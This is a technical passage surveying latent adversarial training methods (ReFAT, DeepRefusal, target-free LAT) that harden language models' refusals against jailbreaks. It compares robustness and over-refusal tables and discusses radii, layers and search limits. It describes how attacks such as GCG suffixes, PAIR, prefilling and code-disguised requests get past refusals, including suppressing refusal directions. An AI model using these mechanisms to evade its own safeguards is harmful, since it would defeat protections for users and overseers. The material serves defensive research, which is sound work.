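ReFAT protects about as well as the methods that search for perturbations, using roughly a ninth as many passes. It is weaker than LAT and CAT against GCG and stronger against PAIR, but on Mistral and Gemma it beat CAT against both attacks. On Mistral, it cut PAIR's success rate to 21.8%, compared with 45.7% for CAT. The LAT results come from a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already released, so its training data differed.

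The models lost little usefulness. After training, Llama-3 answered 97.6% of the harmless but risky-sounding XSTest requests, up from 97.2%, while Mistral's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. The training data included 150 other XSTest examples, which probably helped keep these rates high.

Yu and colleagues argue that the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation. They ranked it against 99 random directions of the same length, and refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked near the top. But this test is easy to pass, because in 4,096 dimensions the best of 99 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 to the worst-case direction. The refusal direction could beat all 99 and still be much weaker than the perturbation PGD would find.

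### DeepRefusal: varying the layers and tokens

ReFAT always perturbs the same layers, whereas DeepRefusal (*Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies them. DeepRefusal selects one refusal direction before training and keeps it throughout. In each pass, it selects each layer with probability $p$, then each token within the selected layers with the same probability, and removes the refusal component there. At $p = 0.5$, this affects about a quarter of all layer–token combinations.

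DeepRefusal samples from an enormous number of possible patterns instead of searching for the worst one, so it trains for good performance on an average pattern. It also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, to counter prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the answer.

The choice of $p$ sets the balance between protection and over-refusal on Llama-3-8B. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task.

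| $p$ | Combinations affected | GCG | CodeAttack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 34% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 22% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

Raising $p$ above 0.5 adds almost no protection and causes many more needless refusals. One possible reason is that later layers can restore the missing component at moderate values of $p$, whereas at $p = 1$ it never returns. The model then has to recognize harmful requests from other features, which may be less reliable.

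The low GCG figure also depends on the harmful answer openings. Without them, GCG succeeded 50% of the time, the same rate as with the openings alone, compared with 2% for the combination.

General knowledge hardly changed, with Llama-3's MMLU score going from 63.8 to 63.6, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. The protection also varied across models. CodeAttack's success rate fell to almost zero on both Llama models and Gemma, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral.

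Xie and colleagues tried recomputing DeepRefusal's direction during training, as ReFAT does, and found it unstable. GCG's success rate rose to 14%, and prefilling attacks, which almost never succeeded against the standard version, succeeded 76% of the time. Since ReFAT worked well with a changing direction, the problem may be how DeepRefusal selects or applies the direction.

### What a single direction leaves out

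A set confined to one direction can include large shifts along it with little downside. Suppose the earlier model has a safety score of 6 and weights $(3, 4)$, and the adversary can change only the first number, but by any amount. The model is safe only if it ignores that number, so training might change the weights to $(0, 4)$. The model can then withstand any shift in the first number, but a shift of 1.5 in the second can still reduce the score to zero, as it could before training.

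ReFAT's failures suggest that something like this happens in practice. Yu and colleagues found that many of the GCG prompts that still succeeded pushed the model into informal dialect or another language, in one case Italian. They suspect the cause is the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction, which used quite different language, and recommend a more varied sample.

DeepRefusal did better in a related test. Xie and colleagues gave Llama-3 harmful requests in French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. The model complied with 20% to 29% of them before DeepRefusal training, depending on the language, and with less than 1% after it. The requests were direct translations, though, with no optimized suffix.

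### How many dimensions does refusal occupy?

Several studies now suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, so narrowing the set to a single direction could leave out others that matter. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients instead of averages to look for directions that influence refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here contains every combination of its basis directions with non-negative weights. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension.

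Directions at right angles aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that barely affect each other anywhere in the network, and found several. They then used GCG to find suffixes that suppress one of these directions, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. An attacker could therefore use text to suppress at least one refusal mechanism that the difference of means misses.

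Other work finds a similar mixture of simplicity and variety:

- Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for 11 categories of refusal, including safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. Typical cosine similarities were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way, and mainly changed the style of the refusal.
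- *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) finds that one direction accounts for most refusals in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more.
- Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, find that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, but that several distinct directions work about equally well.
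- *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that needless refusals are spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful requests.

These results are compatible because one direction can be enough to control refusal even if others can control it too. An attacker needs only one that training didn't cover.

Training on one direction can still protect against others. Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on Llama-3 by manipulating the model's activations along two alternative refusal directions, built to be orthogonal and independent in the sense above. The attacks' success rates fell from 90.6% and 46.8% to zero. CAT likewise protected against suffix attacks outside its perturbation set, but a developer can't assume that protection will extend this way in another model.

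### How training shapes the geometry

The number of dimensions can depend on how a language model was trained. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces it partly to the way refusals begin. If every refusal in the training data starts with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", every harmful example pushes the activations in much the same direction.

The paper measures this with the stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ is

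$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank equals 1 when a single direction accounts for all the variation, and grows as the variation spreads across more directions. For a table recording only the first token of each refusal, it is one divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank of forty refusals is therefore 1 if they all start with the same token and 8 if they are split evenly among eight first tokens.

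Labunets fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. More openings raised the stable rank of refusal activations and made suppressing a single direction less effective. The comparison is fairer because it used versions of the model that refused at similar rates, but it covers only one small model and harmless questions. If the result holds more widely, varying the refusals in LAT's training data would be an easy addition to any perturbation set. It would also make a set with only one direction less suitable.

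LAT itself also changes the geometry. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared Llama-2-7B before and after LAT with perturbations confined to a ball at layer 4. Refusal became concentrated in fewer directions, although they had expected the perturbations to spread it over more. Two components accounted for about 75% of the variance in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, up from about 54% before LAT. Most of the increase was in the second component, which went from 5% to 20%.

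The model resisted manipulation better when the refusal direction came from another model. When the direction came from its own activations, it was slightly more vulnerable than the original, although the margins of error overlap. Resistance to another model's direction is therefore a poor test of robustness, and training on a ball with thousands of dimensions doesn't ensure that the defence uses many of them. The evidence comes from one older model and doesn't measure resistance to jailbreak prompts.

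### Learning a varied set of directions

Chen and colleagues' target-free LAT is a compromise between one fixed direction and a full ball. The adversary learns $K$ unit directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and adds one at a time, scaled by a strength $\lambda$, to every token at a shallow layer. The main experiments use 64 directions at layer 10.

Without a target answer, the adversary judges each direction by the average shift it causes at layer 20 over a batch of harmful prompts. If one direction moves half the prompts by $(3, 0)$ and the other half by $(-3, 0)$, its average is zero, so only consistent effects count. The averages $c_1, \dots, c_K$ form the columns of a matrix $C$, and the adversary maximizes its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values:

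$$\max_{v_1, \dots, v_K} \|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v_k\| = 1$$

With two columns of equal length $a$ and cosine similarity $c$, the nuclear norm is $a(\sqrt{1+c} + \sqrt{1-c})$. A few cases show what this rewards:

| Average shift from $v_1$ | Average shift from $v_2$ | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | 4.24 |
| $(3, 0)$ | $(1.8, 2.4)$ | 5.69 |
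| $(3, 0)$ | $(0, 3)$ | 6.00 |
| $(3, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 4.00 |
| $(6, 0)$ | $(6, 0)$ | 8.49 |

In the first three rows, the shifts are the same size, and the score rises as they become more different. Shrinking one shift, as in the fourth row, lowers the score. The last row shows that the objective doesn't guarantee variety, since two identical shifts score highest if they are large enough.

Both effects appear during the search. Chen and colleagues track the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the shifts at layer 20 use. It started at 55 with random directions, dropped to 22 after one step as the shifts became stronger, and then recovered to about 42. Over the ten steps, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% to 67%.

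Semantic entropy groups outputs by meaning and is higher when there are more groups of similar size. Among harmful outputs, it rose from 0.07 with the random starting directions to 0.70 with the learned ones. With natural logarithms, 0.70 corresponds to about two equally common meanings per prompt, far fewer than 64. The comparison doesn't include targeted LAT, so it doesn't show that the learned directions produce more varied answers than targeted LAT does.

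The next table compares the finished models. The jailbreak figure is the average score over seven attacks from StrongREJECT, which rates how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Over-refusal is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model refuses. DAT is the method that adds generated prompts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: jailbreak | Over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: jailbreak | Over-refusal | Mistral-7B: jailbreak | Over-refusal |
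|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 5.6% | 15.7 | 10.0% | 50.8 | 1.2% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 6.6 | 38.4% | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 16.7% | 7.2 | 29.9% | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 9.0 | 18.1% | 6.7 | 32.3% | 11.9 | 3.9% |
| DAT | 8.7 | 15.4% | 6.3 | 27.4% | 10.9 | 3.3% |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 12.5% | 4.2 | 19.5% | 5.3 | 4.2% |

ReFAT and DeepRefusal, which use one direction, protect about as well as targeted LAT and cause fewer needless refusals on all three models. Narrowing the set therefore seems to reduce protection against these attacks only a little. Target-free LAT has the best average result against jailbreaks on every model, and the fewest needless refusals of the trained models on Qwen and Llama. Its scores on general ability tests are within 3 points of the original models'.

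Much of Target-free LAT's lead comes from its results against CodeChameleon, an attack that hides requests in code. On Llama-3, it scores 8.3 against this attack, while the other trained models score around 19. This difference accounts for almost three-quarters of its lead over DAT on that model. Chen and colleagues think the adversary finds coding-style answers by itself, and some of the learned directions do produce them.

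To test whether variety is the cause, they trained Qwen with all 512 directions from a larger search, with the 64 most dissimilar, and with one direction aimed at a fixed answer. The 64 worked as well as the 512, and both beat the single direction. They conclude that variety matters more than number. But the set of 64 is both larger and more varied than the single direction, so a run with 64 similar directions would be needed to separate the effects of number and variety.

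The search takes about 0.012 seconds per direction, compared with 0.85 seconds for each targeted LAT perturbation. A full set of 64 directions therefore takes about as long as one targeted perturbation, but needs roughly 64 times the memory for activations.

Even 64 directions span less than 2% of a 4,096-dimensional space. Training also averages the loss over them, so one poorly defended direction can go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues add that fixed directions can only approximate the shifts that real jailbreaks cause, which probably follow curved paths that depend on the prompt.

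## How large should the set be, and which layers and tokens should it cover?

The effect of a perturbation radius depends on whether it limits each activation separately or all of them together. Suppose the adversary may perturb 100 tokens at four layers, or 400 activations. If each activation has its own limit of 1, the joint perturbation can be as long as $\sqrt{400} = 20$, whereas a single limit of 1 shared by all 400 keeps the joint length to at most 1. Two papers that both report a radius of 1 could therefore allow joint perturbations whose maximum lengths differ by a factor of 20.

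### Separate limits, shared limits and budgets

Giving each activation its own perturbation limit makes the set a product set, like the box in robust optimization, while a single limit shared across all activations makes it an ordinary ball. A budget set would let only a certain number of activations reach their individual limits.

For small perturbations, the damage depends on how sensitive the loss is to each activation. If $g_i$ is the length of the loss's gradient at activation $i$, the largest possible increase in loss is approximately

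$$\text{separate limits: } \epsilon\sum_i g_i \qquad\qquad \text{shared limit: } \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

With a budget of $\Gamma$ full moves, it is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $g_i$. The table gives the values for a radius of 1 in two cases. In the first, all 400 activations matter a little, each with $g_i = 0.05$. In the second, only one matters, with $g_i = 1$. The whole gradient has length 1 in both cases.

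| Limit | Longest joint perturbation | Increase in loss: all 400 matter | Only one matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for every token and layer | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| One per layer, shared by its tokens | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One for everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Budget of 20 full moves | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |

The choice between separate limits and a budget makes no difference if one activation controls the outcome, but it makes a large difference if the adversary can combine many small pushes, because separate limits allow all of them at full strength. Separate limits suit a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request, since it changes nearly every token's activations. If a jailbreak only swaps a few words near the end, a budget would describe it better, because only those tokens and the ones after them change. DeepRefusal chooses layers and tokens at random, which resembles a budget, but it doesn't search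 for the worst places.

A longer prompt gives the adversary more total room when each token has its own limit, but less room per token when all tokens share one. For example, a shared L2 limit of 6, spread evenly, allows each token to move by 0.6 in a 100-token prompt and by 0.3 in a 400-token prompt. A shared limit that suits short requests may therefore be too tight for long ones.

Joint length also understates what an adversary can do with several layers. The residual stream is a running total, so pushes at successive layers accumulate. If the adversary pushes one token by 1 in the same direction at four layers, the joint length is 2, but the token's activation ends up about 4 away from where it would have been. (This assumes that the layers in between neither enlarge the change nor correct it.)

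### What the published radii mean

Recent LAT recipes use a wide range of settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) train LAT models as a baseline for their own defence, which adjusts activations while the model runs. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) use LAT to protect language models that classify text. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses LAT to stop models from repeating private details in their prompts.

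| Recipe | Model | Layers | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merzouk and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Embedding, 8, 16, 24, 30 | 6 |
| Assogba and colleagues | Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters | Embedding, 8, 16, 24 | 6 |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | Ministral-8B | 7, 16, 25, 32 | 2 |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | Gemma-2-9B | 8, 19, 29, 38 | 2 |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | OLMo-2-7B | 6, 14, 22, 29 | 2 |
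| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 |

The last three rows show the best layer-radius pairs that He and colleagues found in their search. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative while an attacker used GCG to append ten tokens. GCG's success rate fell from at least 97% on every model to 2% on Llama, 10% on Qwen and 14% on Pythia.

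None of the four papers specifies whether its limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt. The LAT formula from He and colleagues bounds a single $\delta$ covering every perturbed token, which suggests a shared limit, and Sheshadri and colleagues write theirs the same way for each layer. But researchers often use this notation loosely, and an implementation could just as easily apply the limit to each token. By contrast, Fu and Wang's radius of 0.05 and the fixed strength in target-free LAT clearly apply to each token.

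Sometimes it is unclear even which norm a radius refers to. He and colleagues also propose a defence that needs less compute, and they list its radius on Llama as 0.5. Its search moves every number by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss, which is the usual procedure for a box. If 0.5 limits each number separately, a perturbation of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each could have a Euclidean length of about 143, whereas a Euclidean limit on the whole perturbation would cap that length at 0.5.

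The papers also don't report the length of the activations at the perturbed layers. This length matters because models such as Llama rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so a perturbation's effect depends on its size relative to the activation. Suppose activations have length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one. A perturbation of length 6 can turn the early activation by up to 37 degrees but the late one by only 3.4 degrees. Activations tend to grow with depth because each layer adds to the running total, so a recipe with the same radius at every layer probably gives the adversary much more power in early layers than in late ones. Recipes would be much easier to compare if papers reported each radius as a fraction of the typical activation length, along with the norm and what it covers.

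### Which layers?

Most of the evidence favours the first half of the network. Casper and colleagues chose an early layer in Llama-2 and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. In He and colleagues' search, the best layers were between about an eighth and a quarter of the way through the network. Merzouk and colleagues confined the adversary to one layer at a time in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and found the largest drops in attack success at layers 8 to 16. Perturbing only the embeddings or only the final layers worked much less well.

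This may be because a perturbation near the end can force the model's next word directly, with few layers left to counteract it. An early perturbation passes through most of the network, which may give training more layers to change in response. It may also help that an early perturbation leaves fewer clean layers before it, from which the model could recover the original request. But perturbing the embeddings leaves no clean layers and still did poorly, perhaps because the embeddings do not yet represent what the text means.

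The best layer also depends on the task, so a layer copied from another paper may not suit a developer's own problem. In Casper et al.'s image classifier, the best layer came right after the convolutional layers, near the end of the network. For their less compute-intensive defence on the 24-layer Pythia model, He et al. perturbed layer 4 for film reviews, layer 12 for spam and layer 18 for a password-matching task.

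Copying layer numbers between models has a similar drawback, because the same number can fall at a different relative depth. Assogba and colleagues list the same layers for all their models, but layer 24 is near the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and just past the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42. *Trusted Model Environment* avoids this by choosing layers at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of each model's depth.

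Perturbing several layers removes the need to find a single best one. Sheshadri and colleagues used four evenly spaced layers, which they moved slightly earlier for backdoors, to layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Merzouk and colleagues found that their five-layer adversary reached any given attack success rate in fewer training steps than any single-layer adversary.

That comparison changes the size of the set as well as its coverage. With a limit of 6 at each layer, perturbing five layers allows a joint perturbation 2.2 times as long as perturbing one. A fairer test would give the single layer a radius of about 13, or cut the radius at each of the five layers to about 2.7. In the paper's other results, raising the radius beyond 1 brought little further benefit, which suggests that extra size alone might not explain the difference. Faster training also doesn't necessarily mean better final protection,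 and the model may lose ability faster too.

An unlearning experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues gives the clearest sign that the right radius depends on the layer. They added LAT to representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains three neighbouring layers. RMU aims to make text about a forbidden subject produce activations close to a fixed random vector at the last of these layers, while leaving the activations for other text unchanged. When the adversary perturbed the first of the three layers, the radius had to be smaller, or the model failed to unlearn at all. Perturbing the middle layer, just before the one with the target, worked best.

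One possible explanation is that later layers enlarge the perturbation. If each layer increased its size by half, a perturbation of 1 would grow to 2.25 after two layers but only to 1.5 after one. The early adversary would then have the same effect with a radius a third smaller. The experiment doesn't measure this growth, but a developer could, by adding a small perturbation at each candidate layer and recording how much it changes the activations in later layers.

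### Which tokens?

He and colleagues study this question in classifiers, where it has an unusually clear form. The classifier makes its decision from the last token's final activation. Their cheaper defence freezes the language model and trains a small correction at one layer,

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

where $R$ confines the correction to a few directions, 64 in the main experiments, and $W$ and $b$ determine what it does there. A good correction moves a perturbed activation back to where it would have been without the attack. Since the classifier reads only the last token, correcting that one might seem enough.

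It isn't, because attention carries information between tokens. At the next layer, the last token $T$ receives a weighted sum

$$o_T = \sum_t \alpha_t\, W_V h_t$$

in which $\alpha_t$ is the share of attention that goes to token $t$ and $W_V$ is a matrix of weights. Suppose the attack changes the last $k$ tokens. The correction repairs the final one but leaves each earlier one shifted by $\Delta_t$. The first theorem gives a lower limit on how far the attention output then moves from its clean value:

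$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1} \alpha_t\, W_V \Delta_t\Big\| - E$$

The term $E$ accounts for any remaining error at the last token and for changes in the attention shares. If nine earlier tokens each get 5% of the attention and shift by 2 in the same direction, and $W_V$ preserves length, the sum has length $9 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 0.9$. Shifts in different directions can cancel out.

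The theorem guarantees a leak only when the sum is larger than $E$. For shifts in a shared direction, He and colleagues derive a condition under which the leak grows at least in proportion to their total size. This condition depends on the smallest attention share among the uncorrected tokens. Since the shares can't add up to more than 1, the condition becomes harder to meet as the attack gets longer. The theorem therefore shows how a leak can happen, but not how large it is in a real classifier.

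The second theorem covers a correction applied to a window of the last $L$ tokens. If it brings each of them to within $\eta$ of its clean activation, and the attack stays inside the window, then

$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \;\le\; \eta\,(a + bL)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the attention weights and how sensitive the attention shares are. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the limit is $3\eta$ for a single token and $22\eta$ for a window of 20. Widening the window thus makes the guarantee weaker but extends it to longer attacks. The theorem also assumes that the correction works. A wider window gives the same small correction more activations to repair, so $\eta$ could rise as well.

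On film reviews with Pythia, widening the defence from the last token to the last 20 cut GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. A second attack, which tries random suffixes, had a low success rate whatever the window. The experiment widened the adversary's set and the correction together, so we can't tell which of them lowered GCG's success rate. Perturbing 20 tokens while correcting only one, and perturbing one while correcting 20, would separate their effects.

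He and colleagues also moved the ten attack tokens while keeping the defence on the last 20:

| Where the attacker adds tokens | GCG success: undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| End | 97% | 26% |
| 90% of the way through | 58% | 34% |
| Beginning | 26% | 24% |

In a review of 300 tokens, the attack in the middle row is about 30 tokens from the end, outside the window, so some protection extends beyond the covered tokens. Attacks at the beginning were hardly affected, but they were already weak because their influence has to reach the last token through attention.

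A model can remain vulnerable to attacks that add tokens even when the perturbations cover every token in its training prompts. Inputs in the password task are 12 to 20 tokens long, so a 20-token window covers them completely. Yet ordinary LAT, which trains all the weights, cut GCG's success rate only from 92% to 88%. The defence that uses less compute cut it to 52%, and adversarial training on actual GCG suffixes cut it to 4%. When a suffix is nearly as long as the prompt, perturbing the original tokens seems to be a poor substitute for training on suffixes.

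A chatbot needs broader coverage than a classifier, because every token of its answer can attend to the whole prompt. If the set leaves out the early tokens, training won't include attacks that act through them. Ordinary LAT needs less complete coverage than a correction at fixed positions, though, because it changes weights that the model uses for every token. Perturbing the whole prompt, as Sheshadri and colleagues do, is the safer default, but it makes the set much larger if each token has its own limit.

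### When more radius stops helping

Merzouk and colleagues found that attack success kept falling as the radius grew, but with clearly diminishing returns beyond 1. They therefore treat the exact value as unimportant and use 6. They reused this radius on Mistral-7B without tuning it, although they trained for 8 steps instead of 30. The success rates of six attacks fell by 82% on average.

A plateau in attack success can also be a reason to choose the smaller value. If a radius of 1 gives most of the protection, a radius of 6 requires the model to withstand many more perturbations for little gain. The ablation measured only attack success, so a radius of 6 could still make the model less useful or more prone to over-refusal. The plateau may also mean that the search rarely reaches the limit, so raising it has little effect.

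### When the set contains a different right answer

A set can be too large even if every activation in it is realistic. Suppose a harmful request and a harmless one have the same number of tokens, and their activations at the perturbed layer are a distance of 8 apart. A ball of radius 8 around the harmful request's activations then contains those of the harmless one. LAT trains the model to refuse at that point, while the loss on benign data trains it to answer there. If the rest of the network receives only those activations, the probabilities of refusing and answering add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 50% or less, however long training lasts.

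Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues described this problem for image classifiers in 2020. A small change to an image can alter what it shows. A classifier that ignores all changes of that size satisfies the definition of robustness, but it is too invariant because it keeps giving the old label when the correct one has changed.

This conflict begins at a smaller radius if the adversary also perturbs benign prompts, as in target-free LAT. Two balls of equal size meet halfway, so a radius of 4 is enough in the example. Setting separate limits for each token can make the overlap harder to notice. If the two requests differ by 3 at each of ten tokens, their joint distance is about 9.5. Separate limits of 3 would therefore include the harmless request, even though a shared limit of 9 would exclude it.

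Clipping activations to their natural range doesn't prevent the conflict, because the harmless request's activations are already within that range. Whitening with a mixed sample of harmful and harmless requests can make the conflict more likely, because it lets the adversary move activations farther from one group towards the other.

The model can get around the perturbation in two ways. If training can change the weights of the layers below the cut, it can move the two requests' activations farther apart. If the activations in those layers are left unperturbed, the model can use them to tell the requests apart, though a real jailbreak would change those activations too.

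A result from Merzouk and colleagues may reflect this conflict. Their main version uses only negative statements, so the right response is always to disagree. Another version adds positive statements such as "I love to help others", with which the model should agree. If the sets around the two kinds of statement overlap, the model is trained to both agree and disagree in the overlap. Among versions that had cut the success of direct harmful requests to 5% or less, the negative-only model scored at least 19% higher than any other on a short form of MMLU.

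But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because training on positive statements alone also reduced usefulness more, and the right response to those statements is always to agree. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that rejecting bad traits requires a narrower change to the model than endorsing good ones. A simple way to test whether overlap contributes would be to retrain the mixed version with a radius of 1. If it does, the gap should shrink.

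### Choosing the radius from an acceptable loss

Since nobody knows in advance where such conflicts begin, a developer could choose the radius by inverse robustness, starting from the acceptable loss. Merzouk and colleagues did something similar with training time when they stopped just before usefulness fell. To apply the idea to the radius, let $m_\ell$ be the typical activation length at layer $\ell$ and set every layer's radius to the same fraction $\kappa$ of it. The developer then solves

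$$\max\; \kappa \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_j(\kappa) \ge U_j(0) - c_j \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \epsilon_\ell = \kappa\, m_\ell$$

where $U_j(\kappa)$ is the trained model's score on usefulness test $j$, $U_j(0)$ is its score after the same training with no perturbation, and $c_j$ is the acceptable drop. The tests should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because a model can keep its MMLU score while refusing all of them.

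Each value of $\kappa$ needs its own training run, but if usefulness falls steadily as the radius grows, a developer can find the best of seven candidates in three runs by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. This is practical for a method like Merzouk and colleagues', which trains in minutes on one GPU.

The same procedure would make comparisons between defences fairer. Assogba and colleagues tune the strength of their defence separately for each acceptable loss of usefulness, from 5% upwards, and report the safest setting within that limit. They include LAT as a single point, trained with a radius of 6. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of the four models but gave up more usefulness than some settings of their method. Models trained with smaller radii might have offered a better trade-off.

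## Can training find the worst perturbation in the set?

LAT's formula asks the model to withstand the most damaging perturbation in the set, but training uses whichever one the search finds. Most developers search with gradient steps, which can stop far short of the worst case. (ReFAT avoids the search, but its perturbation may not be the worst one either.)

### A search gives only a lower bound

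Following the gradient uphill finds the maximum reliably when the loss is concave in the perturbation, meaning that it has the shape of a single hill. A network's loss generally doesn't. Even a single number can cause trouble. Suppose the adversary chooses $\delta$ between −2 and 2, and the loss is

$$L(\delta) = 3 + 3\delta + \delta^2$$

This curve is lowest at $\delta = -1.5$ and rises on both sides. The worst perturbation is $\delta = 2$, where the loss is 13. But a search that starts at −1.8 moves left as it increases the loss, and stops at −2, where the loss is only 1. The developer can check both ends when the perturbation is one number, but this kind of check is infeasible with 4,096 numbers per token.

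PGD's answer $\hat\delta$ always belongs to the set, so

$$L(\hat\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\delta)$$

A low loss after the search therefore has two possible explanations: the model is robust, or the search failed.

In experiments on image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs reached many different local maxima with similar losses, which suggests that PGD does about as well as a gradient method can. An isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist, and activations in a language model may behave differently from pixels.

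A gradient-guided search can also do worse than a random one. He and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier built on Qwen2.5-3B and trained with their lower-compute defence. GCG, which uses gradients to choose its suffix, succeeded 26% of the time, while random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time. GCG did worse despite testing more candidates (ten rounds of 128, against at most 500 random suffixes). He and colleagues suspect that the random suffixes exploited the classifier's bias toward one of its two answers, a bias GCG had not fully exposed.

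### What Danskin's theorem requires

To train the weights, a developer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss, $\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, \delta)$. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives it. Suppose the set is closed and bounded, the loss and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous, and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*)$$

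The developer can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary training step. Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify adversarial training, and LAT follows the same procedure.

The theorem doesn't cover a perturbation that raises the loss but isn't the worst in the set. Suppose the loss is $1 + \theta$ under perturbation A and $1.1 - 2\theta$ under perturbation B. At $\theta = 0$, B is worse, but the search returns A. A training step to $\theta = -0.1$ then lowers the loss under A from 1 to 0.9 but raises the loss under B from 1.1 to 1.3. The developer sees the logged loss fall while the worst-case loss rises. A later search may find B and allow training to correct this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

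The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so even an exact solution soon goes out of date as training updates them. Merzouk and colleagues take four weight updates for each perturbation, so the theorem could justify at most the first update. Reusing the perturbation saves computation, and small updates may not change the worst case much.

### How far the search can travel

The search covers only the part of the set that its steps can reach. How far it can go depends on the number of steps $K$, the step size $\alpha$ and the kind of step:

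| Kind of step | Movement in one step | Farthest distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient rescaled to length 1 | Length $\alpha$ | $K\alpha$ |
| Sign of the gradient | Each of $d$ numbers moves by $\alpha$ | $K\alpha\sqrt{d}$ |
| Adam, with steady gradients | Each number moves by about $\alpha$ | About $K\alpha\sqrt{d}$ |
| Unscaled gradient | $\alpha$ times the gradient's length | Depends on the gradients |

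Adam, a common optimizer, divides each number's gradient by its recent typical size, so 16 steps of 0.001 from zero move each number by about 0.016. An activation of 4,096 numbers then moves a distance of about $0.016 \times \sqrt{4096} \approx 1.0$. If the radius is 6 for each token, the projection never changes the perturbation, and a radius of 60 would give exactly the same training.

The reachable region is also roughly a box rather than a ball. Each number can move by at most 0.016, so a perturbation can have a length of 1 only if nearly all the numbers move at once. A shift of 1 in a single neuron is well inside a ball of radius 6, but this search can't reach it.

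The conclusion changes if all tokens share one limit. With 100 tokens, the same steps can produce a joint perturbation of length 10, which exceeds a shared limit of 6. The limit would start to take effect at about 35 tokens.

Merzouk and colleagues use 16 steps and a radius of 6 on a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, but their paper doesn't give the optimizer, the step size or the starting point. Sheshadri and colleagues leave out the same details. Merzouk and colleagues find that returns diminish beyond a radius of 1, as we would expect if the search could travel only about that far. However, they also report that attack success kept falling slowly beyond 1, and raising the radius would have had no effect if the search never reached it.

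*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports eight search steps, a learning rate of 0.001 and a radius of 2, but doesn't name the optimizer. If the search used Adam and started at zero, each token's perturbation could reach a length of about 0.5, a quarter of the radius. If it used unscaled gradients, they would need an average length of at least 250 for the perturbation to reach the full radius.

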